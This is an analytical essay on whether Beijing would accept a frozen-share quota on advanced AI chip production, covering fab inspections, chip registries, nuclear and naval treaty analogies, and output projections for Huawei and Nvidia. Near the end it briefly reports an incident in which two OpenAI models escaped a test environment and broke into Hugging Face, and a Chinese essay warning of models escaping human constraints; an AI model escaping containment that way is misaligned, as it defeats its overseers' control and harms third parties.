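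Calling the promise an amnesty would make it harder for China to accept, because it would imply a pardon for breaking rules that China considers illegitimate. China's commerce ministry describes the controls as an abuse that has harmed the "legitimate rights and interests" of Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). A clause barring both sides from using declarations as grounds for penalties would give the same protection without an admission of guilt. An international inspectorate could also give governments only totals and keep serial numbers and suppliers' names to itself, although Washington would want those records to help it spot machines that arrived later.

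### Checking a Chinese fab

Inspectors would need a list of every fab with machines that can make advanced chips, whatever it makes now. They would count the machines of every type at each fab, not only the lithography machines, because a production line can't run faster than its scarcest type of machine allows.

The inventory shows the most that a fab could make. Inspectors could compare several sets of records to find out what it did make in the base year. Purchases of blank wafers, minus any increase in stocks, should equal the number of wafers the fab started, including test wafers. A 7 nm-class wafer needs more exposures and etching steps than an older type, so it uses more photoresist (a light-sensitive coating) and more etching gases. This helps inspectors tell the two apart in a fab that makes both. The fab's software also logs each wafer's progress from machine to machine. A fab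 could alter these logs, but it would struggle to make them agree with the records of its wafer and chemical suppliers, some of which are abroad. This check exposes those suppliers too, so the promise would have to cover them.

Electricity use is less informative. Clean-room ventilation and cooling run day and night even when few wafers pass through, so it is much easier to tell from a meter that a fab has stopped than that its output has fallen from 20,000 wafers a month to 15,000.

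Inspectors would then follow the dies out of the fab. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that gives each advanced chip an identifier and records it from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. It rates this as feasible in the near term. Inspectors would have to account for the dies at every step. A thousand wafers of Ascend 950s hold about 143,000 dies, of which 50,000 would work at the illustrative yield of 35%. At a yield of 40%, 57,000 would work, and the extra 7,000 dies are enough for 3,500 chips. Inspectors would therefore have to observe die testing as well as count wafers.

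Counting the HBM stacks used at the packaging plant is another way to check the number of chips, since the two should match. This would not work for the Ascend 950PR, which has no HBM.

### What the verification papers judge feasible

Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in. The paper judged new chips easier to track than existing ones, because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced types. It estimated that chips that securely report their own location were at least two years away.

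By 2026, some location checks looked closer to being usable. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examined methods that the United States could introduce in about a year, including one that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers trusted servers. They consider site visits effective but expensive, and video inspections cheaper but easier to stage, for instance with AI-generated footage. These methods work on chips that someone has already registered, so inspectors would still have to check the fabs for unregistered ones. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a country would need large-scale smuggling or fabrication to avoid a registry that covered most chips.

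*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of various measures. "High" means no technological obstacle remains, "medium" means implementing the measure would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Detecting the construction of new fabs | High |
| Verifying that a fab has shut down | High |
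| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting working fabs | Medium |
| Controlling chipmaking equipment and materials | Medium |
| Verifying that new chips contain the required monitoring hardware | Low |

On these ratings, a quota is harder to verify than a complete halt. Barnett and colleagues argue that rival states could check "with ease" that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips, since satellite images and electricity use would reveal a working fab. Under a quota the fabs keep working, so someone has to go inside to find out how much they make.

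The existing proposals give little guidance on declaring and checking past output. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Two include production caps and three include fab inspections, but none includes both. The two with caps rely on tracking chips through production.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is workable and that nobody can build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today. Their argument relies on the dominance of TSMC, ASML and three foreign memory makers, most of which China is trying to do without. It still partly applies, because a 7 nm-class fab without EUV is also large and depends on machines that are hard to get. They leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, as well as how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, which are probably the hardest parts of a Chinese quota.

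### Hidden lines, switched lines and closed doors

An undeclared line inside a known fab is more likely than a secret fab. Reuters' sources said that Hua Hong developed its 7 nm-class process at Fab 6, which its website lists for 28 and 22 nm chips. A declaration limited to "advanced" fabs could have left that plant out.

China can show inspectors a production line, but it can't easily prove that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes this asymmetry as a general problem in arms control. Inspectors deal with it by checking declared sites closely, searching separately for omissions and accounting for inputs that are limited in number. If toolmakers' records show 100 machines of one type in China and inspectors find 92, China has to explain the other eight. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes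 to be effective, including for chip production.

Omissions from the declaration matter more as the limit gets tighter. A production line making 4,000 wafers a month equals a fifth of a 20,000-wafer baseline, but more than half of the 7,600 wafers that would remain after a 62% cut.

A line that makes both phone and AI chips needs a different kind of check. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip does, and their draft leaves the definitions and monitoring methods to an annex. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors could infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking a finished chip apart. They could register each set of masks and compare sample dies with the registered design. Since a fab can change masks between visits, this would probably require cameras or resident inspectors. The same paper suggests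 enlisting Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which sell chip-design software, but that would reveal little about a designer using Chinese software.

A fab might also have genuine security reasons to refuse entry. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. SMIC would want to protect its manufacturing recipes, and a fab that makes military chips would have more to protect. Under the draft treaty, a fab that nobody can monitor must stop making AI chips, so nobody has to decide whether its reasons are genuine. That rule is workable if inspectors see only what they need for the count. Otherwise China could lose much of its quota for protecting secrets unrelated to AI.

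### What China would ask to inspect

China would not admit inspectors to SMIC unless Chinese inspectors could visit TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Those companies process most of the world's advanced wafers, so China would have far more output to check than the United States would. China would also ask to see American data centres, to confirm that the chips were at the locations recorded in the registry.

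TSMC would be the hardest case. Most of its advanced fabs are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, and the Taiwanese government would regard Chinese officials in those fabs as a security threat. TSMC would also have more to lose than SMIC, because SMIC is less advanced and its visitors would have more to learn.

Washington is very unlikely to accept China's own figures without a check, but both sides might accept inspectors from third countries at SMIC. OPEC+ needed a similar compromise for its capacity audit because Russia, Iran and Venezuela, all under American sanctions, objected to an American firm, according to Business Recorder's *OPEC+ members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan* (2025). The group expected to appoint an Indian firm for Russia and Venezuela.

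Data centres, especially those that do military or intelligence work, raise the same conflict between openness and security. Harack and colleagues think special hardware could monitor chips without revealing exactly where they are, but preparing to verify rules on AI computing would take at least a year and perhaps several.

Neither China nor the United States could fully account for its existing chips at first. According to Epoch AI, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have an identifiable corporate owner. About 1.1 million of the others are attributed to China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, think further work could trace many of the remaining chips but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. China would have as much reason as the United States to ask about those.

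### Whether governments can count chips as they counted ships

Some American critics oppose any binding limit on AI because they think it would be too hard to verify. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026, argues that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, which the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used to limit battleships. A model's parameter count is a poor measure of its capability, and a research programme that breaks the rules looks the same as one that follows them. As historical warnings, the think tank notes that Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934, after the other powers had planned their fleets around it, and that the Soviet Union began a vast secret weapons programme immediately after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

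The point about parameters and research is a good argument against limits on models, but a production quota would count wafers and chips. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on the draft treaty, argues that the chip supply chain would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret.

The historical examples don't show that counting fails. Japan left the naval treaties openly, so better inspections would not have kept it in. Harack and colleagues note that the naval powers could learn enough by watching one another, without special access. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.

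A fab is harder to monitor than a shipyard because outside observers can estimate the size of a battleship under construction, but they can't tell whether a fab's wafers are for phones or AI chips. Governments could probably count chips well enough to enforce a quota, but they would have to give each other's inspectors far more access than the naval treaties required.

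## The argument that Beijing would refuse a frozen share

Inspections matter only if China agrees to a quota in the first place. The case that it would refuse a frozen share has four premises:

1. China's small share of chip production is a temporary disadvantage, and a frozen share would make it permanent.
2. Beijing regards the export controls that caused much of the disadvantage as illegitimate.
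3. Self-reliance in chips is settled Chinese policy.
4. Beijing expects to catch up, so it values what China could make in future above what it makes now.

Chinese officials have not received a proposal for a frozen share, so the evidence for how they would respond is indirect. It comes mostly from what they say about the controls and how they have treated unequal limits on nuclear weapons.

### Would China's share grow without an agreement?

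China loses from a freeze only if its share would otherwise have risen. Measured in wafers, it probably would have risen. If SMIC's advanced capacity grows by a third in 2027, as Patel and colleagues expect, and the world's grows by 14%, China's share would rise from about 5.5% to about 6.4%. If China instead started from Nikkei's figure of 20,000 and were to reach the target of 100,000 in the same year, its share would rise from 2% to 8%.

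China's chip production may be falling further behind when measured in computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's share of the combined output of Huawei and Nvidia falls from 3.7% in 2026 to about 1% in 2028. The 2028 figure is a low estimate, but even if it were twice as high, China would do better with a share frozen at the 2026 level, because the freeze would limit Nvidia too.

Chinese officials are unlikely to see it that way. *Back to the Future*, a mid-2025 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the Biden administration's chip controls as a "freeze-in-place" strategy. The controls held the chips China could buy at a fixed level while American chips improved, so that the gap would grow as wide as possible. A frozen share would do nearly the opposite by keeping the gap from growing, but it would still come from the same government and leave China in the same place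 in the ranking. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict chipmaking equipment and fabrication research, so China could not use the freeze to prepare for its end.

The longer the agreement lasted, the more permanent the disadvantage would become. Scher and colleagues want their limits to hold until the dangers of superintelligence are under control. Nobody can say when that would be, so Beijing would have to plan as if the freeze were permanent.

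### China's objections to the controls

The US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, and two Chinese ministries condemned it the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry said the United States had "abused export controls" and departed from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

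China makes the same complaint in more general terms in its proposals for governing AI. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, the Chinese government called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain. A frozen share would be hard to reconcile with these positions, because it would give countries with no chip industry a quota of zero and give China a quota that reflects the coercion it opposes.

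But Beijing still deals with the government that imposes the controls it condemns. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen two days later, he asked for relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" and for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In 2016, Iran similarly denounced an oil freeze and then accepted a limit on better terms.

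China does not object to every unequal treaty, either. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, and China, one of the five, defends it. At the United Nations in October 2026, its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, insisted that non-proliferation must not undermine developing countries' right to peaceful nuclear energy (Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026)). China can evidently accept combining a right to develop a technology with unequal limits on its most dangerous use, at least when the limits favour China.

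If Beijing sees the controls as illegitimate, it would probably reject a quota based on China's recent output with no correction for their effect, but it could still accept a small quota that negotiators reach some other way.

### Self-reliance as policy

Few Chinese policies have as much political backing as self-reliance in chips. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi told senior officials to recognise where China lagged and concentrate on mastering core technologies, including advanced chips. That October, the Communist Party's Central Committee recommended that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 include extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits. In August 2026, Li Chao, an official at the state planning agency, also promised "decisive breakthroughs" in chip technology, according to Ma Tong's article in the state newspaper Global Times,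 *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026).

Companies are acting on the policy. Ma Tong reports that Huawei has brought forward its next flagship AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to early 2027, and plans an upgrade every year until 2029. The chip designer MetaX says it has been mass-producing a processor with an entirely domestic manufacturing process since May. According to Ma Jingjing in the same newspaper, Shanghai Micro Electronics, which makes lithography machines, says that Chinese production lines have processed more than 10 million wafers with its equipment. Those are "dry" machines, which can't print as finely as the immersion machines that SMIC needs for 7 nm-class chips, so the figure is weak evidence about AI chip production.

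Looser American controls probably wouldn't change the policy. Srabanti Chowdhury, an engineer at Stanford University, told Feingold in *US policy pivot on chip sales in China* that she expected China to treat any easing as "a temporary opening" and keep investing in its own fabs. Soon after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. Easing could also give China another reason to invest, according to Rhodium Group. If Washington lets Nvidia sell better chips to China whenever Huawei's improve, then progress at Huawei gets China better foreign chips as well as better domestic ones.

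It is less clear that self-reliance conflicts with a quota. According to Rhodium Group, the policy aims to avoid leaving the country's security and economy at the mercy of its main adversary. That aim concerns who makes China's chips and the machines used to produce them, while a quota limits only the number of chips. China could fill a small quota entirely with chips made with domestic designs, memory and tools.

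One way the draft treaty would bring back the conflict is by giving Washington a veto over a Chinese toolmaker's sales to SMIC. That would preserve the dependence the policy is meant to end. Beijing would probably fight harder over that clause than over a percentage point of quota.

The other is the depth of the cut. After a 62% cut, China might have 7,600 wafers a month left, fewer than the 10,700 or so needed for forty million phone processors. If the quota covered every advanced wafer, Huawei couldn't make all its own phone chips, even if it made no AI chips, and would have to go back to foreign fabs for the rest. A quota that covered only AI chips would avoid this.

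### What Beijing expects to make later

Industry observers in the Chinese press sound certain that China will catch up. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, told Ma Jingjing in November 2026 that the gap with the international frontier was "no longer wide". He predicted much greater breakthroughs within three years, whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls.

State newspapers have little reason to print anything more pessimistic, though they do print some doubts. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told Ma Tong that China's advanced manufacturing still lags behind the global leaders, and that clever chip designs can't make up for this. China apparently missed its wafer target in 2025, which supports his view. Xi and his advisers may privately agree more with Liu than with Xiang.

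They wouldn't need to be confident to turn down a frozen share, however. Suppose they think China will either rise to 15% of the world's AI computing power or, if the chip drive disappoints, fall to 1%. A freeze at the 2026 level would guarantee 3.7%. If p is the probability of success, China's expected share without an agreement is:

expected share = 15% × p + 1% × (1 − p)

This is greater than 3.7% whenever p is above about 0.19, so a one-in-five chance of catching up would be enough to make the freeze look like a bad bet. The 15% is invented, and the calculation leaves out any benefit to China from a slower and safer race. But the calculation shows why even good forecasts of Chinese failure might not persuade Beijing to accept a frozen share.

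If the same optimism is justified and the breakthroughs are three years away, China would lose little output under a freeze that ends in three years, provided that its toolmakers can keep working in the meantime.

### China and nuclear arms limits

American officials have asked China for years to join nuclear arms limits with the United States and Russia, and China has refused. In July 2020, the United States and Russia had about 6,000 warheads each and China had roughly 300. That month Fu Cong, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, gave China's usual answer, that if the United States came down to China's level, "China would be happy to participate the next day" (Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*). He added that everyone knew this wasn't going to happen, and in an interview published by the ministry he said he did not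 expect it in the near future, "maybe not in my lifetime".

That October Fu called pressure on China to join the talks "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible", according to the ministry's summary, *Fu Cong Interviewed by the Russian Newspaper Kommersant* (2020). He also said that China had to keep the size of its nuclear force vague for its deterrent to be effective. Beijing could make a similar argument against inspections of its fabs.

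China's position had barely changed by 2026. A Chinese white paper on arms control in November 2025 did not commit to limiting any particular weapons system, according to Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025). When New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, the foreign ministry said that China's forces were on a "totally different scale" and that it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" (Ahram Online's *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'*). On 16 October another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, again called the demand unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible (China News Service). By then China's arsenal had doubled. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in January 2026 that China had 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az.

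China has since shown hints of flexibility. The day before Mao spoke, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that arms control consultations were possible if the United States created the conditions, above all by respecting China's key interests (Sputnik). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but not to any limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would negotiate.

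Trump also told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if he cut 2,000 of his. That cut would leave the United States with about 3,040 warheads, nearly five times as many as China has. If Trump's account is accurate, China has moved a long way from demanding equality. But he is the only source for the offer. He also called the cut "a hard thing" to do, so the offer may have been a polite way of refusing.

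If the reported offer were applied to chips, the leading producers would cut production deeply while China kept its output at the current level. In the earlier example, China would then have 5% of the total, instead of the 2% it would get under a frozen share.

China's older demand for equal levels would be impossible to meet with chips, because the rest of the world would have to give up about 98% of its advanced production to match China's 20,000 wafers a month. The other way to reach equality is for China to build up. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, remarked in 2020 that a nuclear deal at equal numbers would have to authorise China to build far more warheads than it had. An equal chip quota would likewise allow SMIC to expand enormously.

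The nuclear record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Beijing was defending a small arsenal against limits that would have left the two large ones roughly as they were. A chip quota would restrain the leaders as well. A 62% cut would take about 650,000 wafers a month from the rest of the world and about 12,400 from China. Chinese diplomats often say that the largest nuclear power has a "special and primary responsibility" to disarm, and they could present the larger cut as the leaders finally doing their part.

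China would also gain more from the leading countries' restraint in AI chips than in nuclear weapons. A few hundred warheads that can survive a first strike will deter a country with thousands, so American nuclear cuts have limited value to Beijing. With AI, there is no obvious level of computing power beyond which a rival's lead stops mattering. A rival with twenty times the computing power can train larger models and run far more copies of them, and China can narrow that lead only by building more chips or getting the rival to build fewer.

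### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

Japan, then a great power, accepted an inferior ratio in 1922. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had asked for 70% of the American figure and settled for 60%.

Japan had good reasons to settle. The navy was taking almost a third of the government's budget, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, knew that Japan could not win a building race against a much larger economy. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines, which made it much harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan.

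Tokyo was willing to accept less than it publicly demanded. American codebreakers were reading the delegation's instructions and knew that it would accept 60%, so the American negotiators waited. Fu Cong's demand for equality may likewise be an opening position, but negotiators can't count on intercepting Beijing's instructions to learn what it would accept.

The Japanese navy grew more resentful of the ratio, especially after a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan asked for parity in 1934, did not get it, and in December gave notice that it would leave the first treaty. That treaty ran until the end of 1936 and required two years' notice, so Japan left on the earliest date it allowed. Even the R Street Institute, which cites the treaty as a warning, says it appeared to work for about a decade.

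The table compares the weaker party's level with the stronger party's in each case. The last row compares the estimates of 20,000 and 60,000 Chinese wafers a month with about 1.05 million elsewhere.

| Case | Weaker party's level as a share of the stronger's | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese and American battleships, 1922 | 60% | Japan accepted, then gave notice in 1934 |
| Chinese and American nuclear warheads, 2026 | 12% | China refuses limits |
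| The same, after an American cut of 2,000 | 20% | China's offer, according to Trump |
| Advanced wafers in China and the rest of the world, 2026 | 2–6% | Nobody has proposed a quota |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan 60% of the American tonnage in capital ships, which was generous for the size of its economy. The United States had a far larger industrial base and could have left Japan well behind in a building race, so the treaty restrained the American navy more than the Japanese. China's share of the world economy, by contrast, is several times its share of advanced chip production, so a frozen share would hold it well below what an economy of its size could eventually support. Japan still renounced the treaty after twelve years, and China would have more reason to abandon a 5% share of chip production, probably sooner.

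China might be slower to leave a treaty if leaving gained it little. When Japan left the interwar naval treaties, it had shipyards ready to build warships. If a chip treaty also controlled chipmaking equipment, China would leave with roughly the fabs it had when it joined, and would need years to expand. But controls on equipment would also make Beijing less willing to sign.

### A freeze with an end date

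There is a strong case against freezing China's share indefinitely. Beijing would have to give up its chance of catching up and accept the results of controls that it calls coercion. The terms would be worse than those it has refused for nuclear weapons. None of the evidence suggests that Beijing would willingly accept such a freeze, and Japan's example suggests that any acceptance wouldn't last long.

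The argument is much weaker for a freeze of two or three years. If Patel and colleagues are right about SMIC's expansion, holding shares at their 2026 level through 2027 would leave China's share of the world's advanced wafers about one percentage point lower than it would otherwise be, and China might gain in computing power. Xi could tell the Politburo that the chip drive was continuing, as long as the agreement did not restrict Chinese toolmakers. He could also point out that the United States and its partners had given up fifty times as many wafers.

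Beijing would want to know what happens when the freeze is due to end. If it lapses unless both governments renew it, China can wait for it to expire. If it continues until both agree to lift it, Washington can keep it in place indefinitely by refusing to agree.

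## The argument that Beijing could accept a limit

The case for refusal assumes that Beijing expects to catch up. If it expects to fall further behind, it could see a limit as a way to stop the gap from widening. The argument for acceptance goes as follows:

1. Without a limit, China may fall further behind.
2. A limit would hold back the leader's growth more than China's.
3. Chinese leaders take the risk of losing control of AI seriously.
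4. Beijing has capped its own industries, so it can live with a production limit.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

The most detailed projections come from Epoch AI, which estimates how many Ascend chips the forecast supply of Chinese HBM could support. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as rival designers take more. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as many.

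Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts, which move in opposite directions.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei (using Chinese HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

On these figures, China's memory makers are catching up while Huawei's chip designs fall further behind. The total gap halves, which seems to contradict the first premise. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's output rises from about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028. It appears to fall from almost 4% to 1% only because the 2026 figure includes chips with foreign memory or no HBM, which the 2028 figure leaves out.

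China's real share will therefore fall only if Huawei can't replace its other sources of memory. Its stockpile of foreign memory is running out. It could keep making chips with phone-type memory, though its roadmap to 2029 shows no plan to. It could also smuggle more memory. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. That memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers the scenario implausible.

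The estimate for 2030 is much rougher and deliberately optimistic about memory. It assumes that Chinese companies will be able to start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and will use 30% of them for HBM, which is built from DRAM. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, an unreleased chip with no published specifications, and that it is eight times as fast as the 950. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Other estimates put China's DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce the result to about 8 to 13 million.

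Even 18 million is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But Beijing would also compare it with the share that a freeze would give China. Huawei's share of the two companies' combined output is 3.7% in 2026. In 2030, 12 million H100-equivalents would be a smaller share than that only if Nvidia made over 310 million, more than three times its projected output for 2028. Nvidia might manage this, since Epoch AI expects its output to quadruple between 2026 and 2028. If it doesn't, China's share in this scenario would dip for a few years and end the decade higher than it is now.

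Other forecasts put China's short-term output higher. Patel and colleagues gave a ceiling of 5 million Ascend 910Cs for 2026, which equals about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the combined output of Huawei and Nvidia. They also thought SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But neither figure accounts for the memory shortage.

McGuire also tested an "aggressive" case, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The 2025 figure matches Epoch AI's current estimate of Huawei's output, so the case is plausible. Even in this case, Huawei's computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 2% by 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. The first premise therefore probably holds for the next two years but is doubtful for 2030.

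Beijing would also have to believe the argument for a limit, and leaders who judged the AI race by models and electricity supply would see little need for one. In a September commentary, Zhou Li (2026) argues that the gap between Chinese and American frontier models keeps narrowing, and cites Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came fourth among 189 in one independent ranking. Zhou also reports a common view in the industry that the main constraint on AI computing has shifted from chips to electricity, and lists China's energy-rich regions among the places now attracting data centres.

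### Stock and flow

The easiest way to defend the second premise is to compare what Nvidia and Huawei would give up. If an agreement held both at their 2026 output, Nvidia would lose more than 70 million H100-equivalents of production in 2028. Huawei would lose little, unless it obtained much more memory than Epoch AI expects.

The effect on the balance between two countries is less simple, because it depends on the chips they have already installed (the stock) as well as those they add each year (the flow). Suppose one side has 40 million H100-equivalents and adds 10 million a year, while the other has 2 million and adds 2 million. If no chips wear out, the ratio between them after *t* years is:

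ratio = (40 + 10*t*) / (2 + 2*t*)

The ratio of the larger side's stock to the smaller side's starts at 20. It falls to 12.5 after one year and 7.5 after five, when the larger side has 90 million and the smaller side 12 million. It keeps falling towards 5, the ratio of their annual production. The smaller side catches up in relative terms because its production is large compared with its existing stock, even though the absolute gap grows from 38 million to 78 million over the five years.

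A frozen share would be less favourable to China. In the example, the smaller side makes a sixth of all new chips, which is about what China would get if quotas followed population. If a frozen share instead allowed the smaller side 0.5 million new H100-equivalents for every 10 million on the other side, the ratio would stay at 20 throughout the agreement. Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's, so a share frozen at that level would slowly make the ratio worse for China.

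| Yearly output of the two sides (millions) | Stocks after five years (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 90 and 12 | 7.5 |
| 5 and 1 | 65 and 7 | 9.3 |
| 10 and 0.5 | 90 and 4.5 | 20 |
| 10 and 0.38 | 90 and 3.9 | 23 |

The second row shows why Beijing might object even to a generous share. Each side makes half as many chips as in the first row, so the smaller side catches up more slowly. If nobody made any chips, the ratio would stay at 20. A production limit doesn't remove existing chips, so it protects the lead of whichever side has more of them, and the United States had over 70% of the world's AI computing power in September 2025. People outside China also suspect that safety can serve the interests of whoever is ahead. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that people should take Anthropic's warnings seriously but should not let them become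 cover for entrenching American labs.

This objection assumes that China's share of new chips is larger than its share of installed ones. The opposite may be true today, because Chinese companies have bought and smuggled many foreign chips. Suppose China started with 8 million H100-equivalents and added 0.4 million a year, while the other side started with 40 million and added 10 million a year. After five years, the ratio of the other side's stock to China's would rise from 5 to 9. If both sides halved their output, it would rise only to 7.2, so a deeper cut would be better for China. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth because they can't trace all of China's chips, though Chinese negotiators would have a better idea.

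Limits on how chips are used would also reduce the advantage the United States gets from its larger stock. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban the largest training runs and keep big clusters under inspection, so the United States could not use its extra chips to train a more powerful model without breaking the agreement. Beijing would be much less likely to accept a production quota without such rules.

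### What Chinese leaders say about losing control

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping himself called for measures to "forestall loss of control", including technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, he told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control". The official Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), also reports that he proposed further dialogue and joint work against misuse. Its summary of his remarks on AI includes no proposal to limit AI development or chips.

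Xi said at the welcoming ceremony that China and the United States both had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. That reading is reasonable, but Xi did not say what the boundaries might be.

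The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further on 16 November. Its essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), by Qing Yuan (2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and might threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

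The rest of the essay offers little support for a production limit. Qing Yuan blames repeated export controls for splitting the AI supply chain and wants governments to leave industry room to experiment. He calls for red lines on safety without saying where they should be. He also proposes that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Chip production is among the most sensitive subjects, so under his approach countries would take it up near the end.

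A July commentary on the journal's website was more explicit. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (2026) responds to an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong says more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but insists that refusing to develop or use AI is never the answer.

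In an interview published by Pekingnology, Xue Lan, who helps lead China's AI safety institute, called loss of control the most concerning kind of AI risk. Chinese policymakers have also been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The security services have other priorities. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks, starting with threats to China's political system and ideology (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He also named two American models as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. An official with those worries might well want more Chinese computing power to defend against American models.

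The closest thing to a test of whether Beijing could accept a limit came that month, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, argued in an essay that AI developers worldwide should slow down. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). But Amodei had also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. And he had asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

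The reply is therefore good evidence that Beijing dislikes a slowdown combined with export controls, but it doesn't show much about how Beijing would view a slowdown on other terms. However, a quota that froze China's share based on its present output, with an American veto over chipmaking tools, would closely resemble the package that Beijing rejected.

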